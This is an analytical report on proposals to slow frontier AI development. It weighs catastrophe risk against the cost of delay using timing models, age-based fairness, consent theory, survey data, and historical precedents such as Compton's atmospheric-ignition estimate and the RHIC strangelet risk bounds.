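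Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt because companies would keep training models under his plan. In contrast, the 2023 open letter, which he didn't sign, called for a six-month stop to training the most powerful systems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that he considers the models of that time too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to any significant degree. His reasoning fits Bostrom's worry about pausing too early.

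The slowdown might add "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities. Amodei believes companies could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they used that time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He expects better testing, more careful operations and a better understanding of what happens inside the models.

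The timing model shows what "greatly reduce" would have to mean for a delay to be worthwhile. Suppose two extra years would halve the risk of catastrophe, and that AI would otherwise prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if the initial risk is above about 3% at the actual death rate, or 9% at the death rate Bostrom assumes (own arithmetic). The true break-even risks are probably lower, because treatments would take time to reach people and existing AI systems would keep helping medical research during the slowdown.

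If alignment work could halve the risk every year, two years might not be enough. At today's death rate, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 1%, which would take 2.3 years from a starting risk of 5% and 4.3 years from 20% (own arithmetic). Optimism about safety research therefore supports a slowdown, and suggests that it should last somewhat longer than two years.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI and promised to let in independent evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. OpenAI had already paused training on its newest model for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group.

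Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Without the US and Chinese governments, the plan's last step can't happen, and companies that slow down voluntarily have to trust one another.

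In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI development depends on how carefully developers train and examine their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats the launch risk as given. It applies only partly to the timing models, in which safety work lowers the risk. But those models still assume that the work happens simply because time passes.

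Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi accepts that good practice solves most problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are badly inadequate for superintelligence.

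Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the research. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

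Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and alignment work halves it every year, a two-year slowdown brings it down to 5%. If the work removes only 10% of the risk each year, the same two years bring it down to 16%, and reaching 5% takes 13 years (own arithmetic). No company has measured which rate is closer to the truth. A slowdown by American companies alone could last long enough to reach 5% only if the faster rate is closer.

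## Who gains from speed and who bears the risk

Most people alive today will still be alive in ten years. If a safe version of a life-saving technology arrives then, they will get it, and an earlier launch would give them only ten better years. Only the roughly 7.6% who would die during the wait, most of them old or sick, depend on the earlier launch for their lives, but everyone bears its risk.

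### A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old

Suppose people can launch a technology now with a 5% risk that everyone dies, or in ten years with a 1% risk, and that a successful launch would end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing. At the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, a 20-year-old has about a 99.3% chance of surviving the wait. Assume an 80-year-old has a 40% chance. The table shows each person's chance of living to benefit, calculated for this report.

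| | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, 5% risk | 95% | 95% |
| Launch in ten years, 1% risk | 98.3% | 39.6% |
| Highest risk at which launching now is better | 1.7% | 60% |

A 20-year-old should prefer to wait, and an 80-year-old to launch the technology now. If a launch today failed, the younger person would lose about sixty years of ordinary life and the older one perhaps ten.

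Waiting is better for anyone whose chance of dying within ten years is below about 4%. In rich countries, people pass that point in middle age. Half the world's population is under about 30, so most people would probably do better to wait. But launching now would let an expected 95% of people live to benefit from the technology, compared with 91.5% if everyone waits. A planner who maximizes expected survivors would therefore launch now, against the interests of the majority, because the old lose much more by waiting than the young gain.

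People also care about each other, so an old person may accept a delay for a grandchild's sake, and a young person may want the technology sooner for a grandparent's. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a position known as prioritarianism. This goes beyond the point that a poor person usually gets more out of $100 than a rich person does. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, and who would therefore benefit from the $100 as much as a poor person would. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person.

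Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick may also die before the odds of success improve.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait on average, because their shorter lives outweigh the fact that their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, but it still favours the rich.

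Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income. Extra consumption does more for poor people, so they should be willing to accept more risk for growth. In his model of yearly AI use, with 10% growth and a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly hazard of up to 4%, compared with 1.7% for the average American (own arithmetic).

These arguments assume that the benefits reach the people who need them most. Bostrom sets aside how countries would share the gains, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others. If new treatments took twenty years to reach poor countries, many old and sick people there would face the same launch risk as everyone else but die before getting the treatments. An advocate who appeals to their interests therefore needs a plan to distribute the technology as well as build it.

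### Are the old worse off than the young?

Bostrom considers four ways to judge how well off people are by the length of their lives. They point to different launch dates.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Pulls it later |
| A longer total lifespan | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier |
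| Reaching about 70, with little gain after that ("full cup") | People who may not reach 70 | Significantly later |

He rejects counting only the years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and one dose of a drug would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old has lived less, but that hardly seems to give the child a stronger claim to the drug, since without it both would die at the same age.

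Total lifespan explains that judgement better. In rich countries, Bostrom expects people now around 80 to have the shortest total lifespans. Younger people can look forward to decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. Since far more people are well below 80 than well above it, the old generally get more weight than the young. High infant mortality makes the pattern less clear in poor countries.

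On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. This makes a successful launch worth less, because much of its value lies in very long lives. The launch risk also matters more, because it threatens young people's chance of reaching 70. In the example above, the 80-year-old's gain from launching now would count for little, so the 20-year-old's interest in waiting would outweigh it.

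Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often accompany it. He sees no reason why more years should stop being valuable to an 80-year-old if medicine restored her to youthful health and her friends could also expect to live for centuries. Even now, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People answering on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients valued the time.

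The hospital study is good evidence that extra years matter to old people, but it doesn't show that their claim to those years is as strong as a young person's claim to reach 70. An 80-year-old may badly want to live and still think it fairer to save someone who has had only 20 years. The patients' answers don't refute "fair innings", a related idea in medical ethics that Bostrom mentions, which holds that people who die young have missed their fair share of life.

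His use of total lifespan also depends on judging people by how long they would live without the technology. On that measure, the lifespans of a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old in a rich country may differ by only a few years. But if the launch fails, one dies at 20 and the other at 80, so giving priority to people whose lives turn out short can favour the young. If everyone's chances count equally, one 80-year-old's interest in launching now outweighs the interest in waiting of about 17 people aged 20. If we instead count the square root of each lifespan, which gives extra weight to short lives, the number falls to about 13 (own arithmetic, assuming 1,400 more years of life after a successful launch).

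### Many deaths at once

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people disagree. The loss of later generations is one reason to think extinction worse, but some people would consider the shared catastrophe worse even if only present lives counted. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out when the expected number of deaths is the same. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares three problems:

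- A one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die.
- A 50% chance that 400 people die.
- The certain death of 200 people.

A certain loss of 200 people and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million have the same expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would deal with the second risk first, because he thinks losing 200 million people would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

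To see how much aversion to catastrophe could matter, let the badness of d deaths be d<sup>k</sup>. If k is 1, only expected deaths matter, and a higher k means stronger aversion. Suppose a ten-year wait removes all the launch risk, but 7.6% of the population dies because of the delay. Launching now then breaks even if its risk of killing everyone is 0.076<sup>k</sup>, which is 7.6% when k is 1 and about 0.6% when k is 2 (own arithmetic).

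| k | Break-even risk for gaining ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 7.6% |
| 1.2 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.6% |

Someone with a k of 2 would therefore accept less than a tenth of the risk that Jones's way of counting allows. The value of 0.84 comes from an experiment by Rheinberger on road accidents, in which people cared more about how often accidents happened than about how many died in each. That experiment involved one to six deaths a year, so it is very weak evidence about eight billion deaths.

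### Fairness can favour the gamble

Aversion to catastrophe can conflict with equality. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate this with the economist Peter Diamond's example, in which one death is expected among two people. A coin toss could decide whether both live or both die, or it could decide which of them dies. Alternatively, one particular person could be certain to die while the other is safe.

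Someone who wants people to end up equal will prefer that both live or die together. Someone who only wants them to have equal chances will object to choosing the victim in advance, but will have no preference between the two coin tosses. Someone averse to catastrophe will like the shared fate least, because it is the only case in which both can die.

With an early launch, everyone wins or loses together. Waiting is closer to choosing the victims in advance, because we can largely foresee that the old and sick will be the ones who die before the technology arrives. Concern for equality can therefore support launching early, even though aversion to catastrophe counts against it.

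The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a similar conflict arises whenever people's risks are independent. If one person is certain to die and another is safe, exactly one dies. Giving each an independent 50% risk is fairer, but creates a 25% chance that both die. The mathematician Peter Fishburn studied the same conflict in his 1984 paper "Equity Axioms for Public Risks". Keeney's theorem doesn't cover a launch that kills everyone together, because those risks aren't independent, but Diamond's example shows that the conflict remains.

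### What people choose in experiments

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 experimental results on choices involving many deaths. They classify 13 as evidence that people accept the more catastrophic option, three as evidence of aversion to it, and three as mixed. For example, in a 1995 study of 222 people, 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

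One explanation is that people dislike singling out victims. In an experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while unequal doses would leave half the islanders with a 5% risk and the other half with 15%. Each choice meant ten expected deaths, although equal doses made very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This looks more like a preference for fairness than a preference for a higher chance of many deaths.

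Wording can also reverse the results. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves exactly 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

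People's aversion to catastrophe also depends on the type of danger. A study of power generation found that people were averse to nuclear catastrophes, while Rheinberger's study of road accidents found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread and lack of control may explain the difference. If so, people might react to a risky new technology more as they do to nuclear power than to driving.

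All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. In small disasters, sharing a fate can spare families grief. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together if one of four planes is defective, since each person's risk is the same either way and nobody is likely to be left to mourn. Few people would see the absence of mourners as an advantage of extinction. The experiments therefore show that people don't always penalize large disasters, but not that they would accept a risk to the whole species.

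### Can anyone impose the risk without consent?

The patient in Bostrom's heart surgery analogy can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch. Bostrom calculates which launch dates serve people's interests, but who has the right to choose the date is a separate question.

Contractualist philosophers address the problem by asking whether an action can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, people must be able to justify what they do on grounds that others could not reasonably reject. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes two ways to apply this test to risk. The ex ante approach judges a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, and the ex post approach judges it by what eventually happens to them.

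*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante approach. This approach explains why many everyday risks are acceptable. If a vaccine gives every child a much better chance of survival, no child can reasonably object to it beforehand, although it may harm a few of them. Such a vaccine is hard to justify under an ex post test, because a child who dies from it has a very strong complaint.

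A launch that improved everyone's prospects could pass the ex ante test without anyone's explicit agreement. But in the earlier example, launching now worsens the 20-year-old's prospects by about three percentage points, while waiting worsens the 80-year-old's by 55 points. Contractualists usually compare individual complaints instead of adding them together. By that method, the 80-year-old's complaint is stronger, no matter how many 20-year-olds would be worse off if the launch happened now.

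Taken literally, comparing complaints one by one could permit enormous risks. Suppose waiting would remove all the danger, but one person would certainly die before the later launch. An early launch with risk x gives that person a 1 − x chance of a long life and gives a healthy young person a chance x of losing one. The dying person has more at stake whenever x is below 50%, so the comparison would let everyone face almost even odds of death for one person's sake (own arithmetic). Anyone who finds this absurd has to let the number of people affected count in some way. It can count on the ex ante approach when people don't know who will benefit, since a policy that saves more people then improves everyone's chances. But people can judge a good deal from their age and health about whether they would survive the wait.

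Suikkanen objects that ex ante views give too much importance to information about identity. Suppose a policy will kill one of a million people, and a sealed envelope contains the victim's name. On an ex ante view, each person has only a tiny complaint until someone opens the envelope, and then the victim has an overwhelming one, although the policy and the death are the same. Suikkanen proposes weighing both the harms that actually occur and the risks people have to live with. On such a view, a failed launch would give everyone a serious complaint, but people who died during a delay would have one too.

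Compensation is another common way to justify imposing risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but must carry insurance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante approach can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices are owed anything after they are harmed. Human extinction poses a more basic problem because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company could share its profits in advance, but people who think the risk is too high would still have to bear it.

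### Delay is imposed too

Advocates of speed can reply that people who are dying haven't consented to a delay either. If a government forbids a launch, an 80-year-old may lose their only chance of a much longer life. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore rule out every launch date, and it would also rule out never launching.

Killing people is different from failing to save them. A laboratory that delays a launch to work on safety leaves its neighbours facing the diseases they already had, while a failed launch creates a new cause of death. The distinction is weaker for a government that stops someone else from launching, because it actively blocks a technology that might save people. The distinction also matters less to someone who thinks only people's chances of survival count.

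Dying patients can sometimes take risks without exposing anyone else. A hospital could offer them an experimental drug that healthy people would refuse, just as volunteers could agree to catch COVID-19 in a vaccine trial. If less dangerous AI systems can produce such treatments, governments could make the treatments available while postponing the launch of a more dangerous system. The case for imposing a global risk is strongest if no such alternative exists.

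A fair decision would also need someone with authority to make it. A company has a conflict of interest, since its owners and staff may gain profit and fame that others won't. An elected government has a better claim to decide for its own citizens, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave out about 96% of the world's population. Children, who would lose the most years of life in a catastrophe, couldn't vote.

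### What the public wants

Recent surveys show that Americans want caution about AI, but the surveys don't measure what chance of catastrophe people would accept for faster progress. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the question about a pause didn't define "safe". The institute's survey report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 adults and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

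Other polls suggest less agreement. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits among 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports that the share who chose a statement about AI's potential to improve life fell from about 52% in 2020 to 43% in 2026, while the share who chose one about its risks rose from about 33% to 49%.

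People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to see AI as a risk and much less likely to see it as a benefit. This fits Bostrom's argument that young people have more reason to wait, but supports it only weakly, because the statement about risk mentioned jobs, privacy and misuse of data, which matter to young people for other reasons.

People who believe AI is dangerous don't always treat it as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, because some voters may doubt that politicians can do anything, and others may have given a quick answer to a question they had hardly considered.

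Many people may also not know they are being asked to accept a risk. The Existential Risk Observatory measures awareness of the danger from AI by asking people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and about 34% of the US public mentioned AI unprompted. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 many people were alarmed to discover that leading AI researchers discuss chances of catastrophe of 10%, 20% or more. Their earlier silence can't count as consent, because they hadn't heard of the risk.

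## What risk of catastrophe experiments have been allowed to run

Several times in the past eighty years, scientists have run experiments that, on some theory, might have killed everyone. They had no agreed limit on acceptable risk, and they seldom estimated what the world would lose by waiting a few more years.

### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that burned up the air or the oceans. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths (own arithmetic).

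In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any calculation could have produced Compton's figure. The Los Alamos analysis gave physical reasons why the reaction could not sustain itself. It left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and called for further work, but gave no number for the risk. Hans Bethe, who was central to the original theoretical work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

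Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he did regard a risk of about three in a million as borderline acceptable. If so, he accepted it to help win a war. The Allies' fear that Germany would build the bomb first had been a strong reason for haste, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945. The bomb could still bring an earlier end to the war with Japan, though historians still dispute how much it contributed to that. Compton's limit is therefore a poor precedent for experiments that have no deadline.

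### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The Sunday Times ran an article headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine the danger.

Their main concern was a hypothetical particle called a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, but theorists had suggested that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A positively charged lump of this matter would gather electrons and be harmless, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei and absorb them. According to Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, once the negatively charged lump weighed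 about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, where it might go on growing until it had consumed the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

This would require several unlikely things all to be true: that strange matter is stable, that very small lumps of it last long enough to grow, that the stable form carries a negative charge, and that a collider can make it.

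### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They strike the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, and have not destroyed it. But when a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products of the collision move forward at great speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it came to rest. In a collider the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

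Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars and then destroy them, which astronomers would see as extra supernovas. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovas in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. Their result implies that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years of running was at most 2 in 100 million.

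The Brookhaven committee instead used the Moon's survival under cosmic rays as evidence. Its revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gives very different bounds depending on which collisions can make strangelets. Cosmic rays contain far more iron than gold, so the Moon's survival is good evidence that iron collisions are safe, but much weaker evidence for gold collisions. The table converts the bounds into expected deaths in a world of six billion people.

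| Evidence and assumption | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supernovas, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovas, destruction over up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron collisions at lower energies are enough | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, "gold" collisions at lower energies are enough | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
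| Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energy are needed | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, "gold" collisions at RHIC's energy are needed | No useful bound | – |

The Moon gives no useful bound if collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the two nuclei. The supernova argument fails if strangelets decay within the millions of years it takes a star to form around them. A strangelet made in a laboratory might need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to reach ordinary matter and start growing.

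### A bound is not an estimate

These figures are upper limits on the chance of disaster, not estimates of it. Someone who has driven safely over a bridge a hundred times can conclude that the chance of collapse on each crossing is probably not much above 1 in 100, but it could be far lower. Similarly, the Moon's survival rules out large risks but can't distinguish a small risk from no risk. Kent stresses that all the evidence was consistent with a risk of zero, and that if current theory is right, the risk was exactly zero.

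The bounds are also less strict than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the lunar figures correspond to the Moon meeting one dangerous strangelet on average. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving in that case. A bound that holds with 95% confidence is three times as high (own arithmetic).

The physicists misinterpreted their own results. In the first version of the Brookhaven report, their weakest bound on the risk was about 1 in 10,000, and they wrote that this still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that they had been thinking about the case in which RHIC was almost certain to destroy the Earth. In that case the Moon would have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its survival would be practically impossible. This argument rules out only near-certain disaster, because at a risk of 1 in 10,000 the Moon would have met about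 one dangerous strangelet and its survival would be unsurprising.

Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk allows up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time (own arithmetic). After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven committee removed the reassuring remarks from its report and said it wasn't trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments based partly on the original version.

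### 120 expected deaths

Kent judges whether a bound is reassuring by itself by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the true risk was equal to the bound. At 2 in 100 million, RHIC would cause 120 expected deaths. He thinks the government would never have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, whatever its scientific value, and guesses that most people would set the limit below ten deaths. Anyone averse to catastrophe would find the gamble worse than the certain loss of 120 people.

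Alvaro De Rújula, who led the European laboratory CERN's panel on the question and co-wrote the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Each person's risk would have been tiny, about equal to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, but health and safety rules routinely consider how many people a hazard affects. De Rújula offered no other way to account for the number at risk.

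Kent compares the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million. Between a few and a few hundred people are typically most exposed to such a site, and a typical accident might kill about five. If the limit for killing five people is a one-in-a-million chance per year, the equivalent limit for killing six billion is about one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. The supernova bound is about two million times higher.

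This comparison depends on treating the board's rule as a limit on total expected deaths. The rule also limits the risk to each exposed person, and RHIC does much better on that measure. At the supernova bound, each person's risk was 2 in a billion a year, 500 times lower than the board's figure. Even the weakest finite lunar bound just meets it (own arithmetic). Kent's version of the rule allows only five deaths per million years, so a laboratory whose staff drive to work would break it many times over. His 120-death comparison is the better argument, because it relies only on a judgement that most people share.

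The 10<sup>−15</sup> figure leaves out future generations. Kent sees no good reason to value a stranger alive today above one born later, and notes that the board gave future people the same protection as present ones. If the population stays at ten billion for the next billion years and people live for a century, extinction would prevent 10<sup>17</sup> lives. That is ten million times the loss he had counted, and it lowers the limit to about 10<sup>−22</sup> a year. He calls this calculation crude and the tighter limit controversial.

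### What Kent says about benefits and delay

Kent considers the objection that he counts an experiment's risks but not its benefits, and calls it partly fair. The objection doesn't affect the 120-death comparison, because people who would refuse to run RHIC if it killed 120 people have already taken its benefits into account. But he accepts that a cost-benefit analysis might show a limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> to be too strict. Basic science has some value, and RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves many lives, though an unforeseen discovery could also do great harm. The chance of a life-saving discovery may be small, but not small compared with 10<sup>−15</sup>.

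Such an argument could show that a risk was worth taking, but not that it was negligible. RHIC's defenders had claimed that its risk was negligible, and Kent says nobody had argued that the risk was worth taking.

He accepts that stricter limits "might indeed delay or preclude" some interesting experiments, and thinks scientists have to live with that. His October 2002 version went further, saying that if nobody could establish a tight enough bound on the risk, there was a case for abandoning an experiment, perhaps until understanding improved or perhaps permanently. The final version omits that passage, but still says that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have reduced the RHIC bounds very significantly. He wants scientists to agree on acceptable limits well in advance and to involve experts who have no stake in the experiment.

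Later work supports his view that waiting would have helped. In 2005, Bostrom and Tegmark estimated how rarely disasters sterilize planets, and also put the risk from accelerators below 10<sup>−12</sup> a year. At that level, ten years of running would cause at most 0.06 expected deaths instead of 120 (own arithmetic). Their method required no new collider, so physicists could have found the better bound before RHIC opened in 2000.

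By not waiting, physicists got RHIC's results a few years sooner, including the creation of a quark-gluon plasma, an extremely hot state of matter that last existed naturally just after the Big Bang. Nobody seems to have argued that getting this result five years earlier was worth 120 lives. But if the true risk was zero, a delay would have set back some science and provided only reassurance.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a different standard, the "asteroid test". It accepts an artificial risk of extinction if that risk is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at about one in a billion a year. The supernova bound of 2 in a billion narrowly fails this test. Kent also doubts the reasoning, because the existence of an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those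 deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

The American judge Richard Posner tried to weigh RHIC's costs and benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Hemel's *The End of the World As We Know It?* explains that Posner took a figure between the published bounds and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years. In a world of six billion people, that means 600 expected deaths, or 60 a year.

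The cost of those deaths depends on the value placed on a life. Hemel cites a median value of a statistical life of about $7 million for American workers. At that value, 600 deaths cost $4.2 billion, about twice the $2 billion he gives as the collider's price. According to a hostile review from the Mises Institute, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each person then alive. At that value, the expected deaths from running RHIC for ten years cost only $60 million (own arithmetic).

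Posner had two reasons for using a figure below $7 million. People in poor countries accept more danger for less money, and people demand less compensation per unit of risk when the risk is very small. The philosopher Peter Singer called the second point "bizarre". Posner attributed this lower demand partly to people's difficulty in grasping tiny probabilities, which makes it a doubtful basis for policy, because failing to grasp a risk doesn't reduce the possible loss.

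If one more year of study would have settled for certain whether the collider was dangerous, going ahead at once would have gained only one year's earlier access to the results. To justify the risk, that year would have to be worth $60 million on Posner's value of life, or $4.2 billion on the American one (own arithmetic). For a $2 billion machine, $60 million is conceivable but $4.2 billion isn't.

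In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) is persuaded by Posner that such risks deserve more attention, but says Posner develops his framework thinly and applies it unevenly. The seventyfold gap between the two prices supports that criticism. Posner's probability is no more reliable, because it lies between two upper bounds, neither of which is an estimate of the risk.

### The reply that theory rules the danger out

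Many physicists thought the exercise was a mistake. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that their case for safety rested mainly on theory, not on the Moon and supernova calculations. Theory suggests that small strangelets are unstable, that stable ones have positive charge, and that violent collisions are unlikely to produce either. Several independent arguments would have to be wrong at once for RHIC to be dangerous. The group saw no reason to delay the collider's opening.

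They also argued that older, lower-energy machines had been more likely to make strangelets, because the chance of producing one falls at higher energies. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts that physicists had searched for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator and at CERN and found none. Jaffe and colleagues complained that critics could get around any empirical bound by inventing sufficiently strange physics. When Hemel asked physicists at Harvard about Posner's figures, one replied that risk-benefit analysis is useful only if the risk isn't zero.

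This is a strong reply, and Kent largely does not challenge it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he lists ways the astronomical bounds could fail, but says that none of them affects the theoretical arguments. He objects that the laboratory had first used the bounds to reassure the public.

Accepting the reply also requires trusting the people who make it. According to the International Business Times, Posner noted that the members of the Brookhaven committee either planned to take part in RHIC experiments or had a deep interest in them. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that the theorists had cared more about calming public fears than about weighing the evidence impartially. That is a good reason to have outsiders check their physics, though it doesn't make the physics wrong.

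### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Even an honest and careful argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, making the total about a thousand times the report's estimate. In a world of 6.5 billion people, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

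A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the top journals, and many papers have flaws that don't require retraction. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

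The supernova argument for RHIC's safety takes about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk estimated with it. The argument did turn out to have a gap, because it didn't account for the fact that people can only observe a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this five years after RHIC started running.

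The result in the example depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the report is wrong. That chance could still be low, because a failed proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, but they answer that an extremely low value needs an argument too, and that nobody had supplied one.

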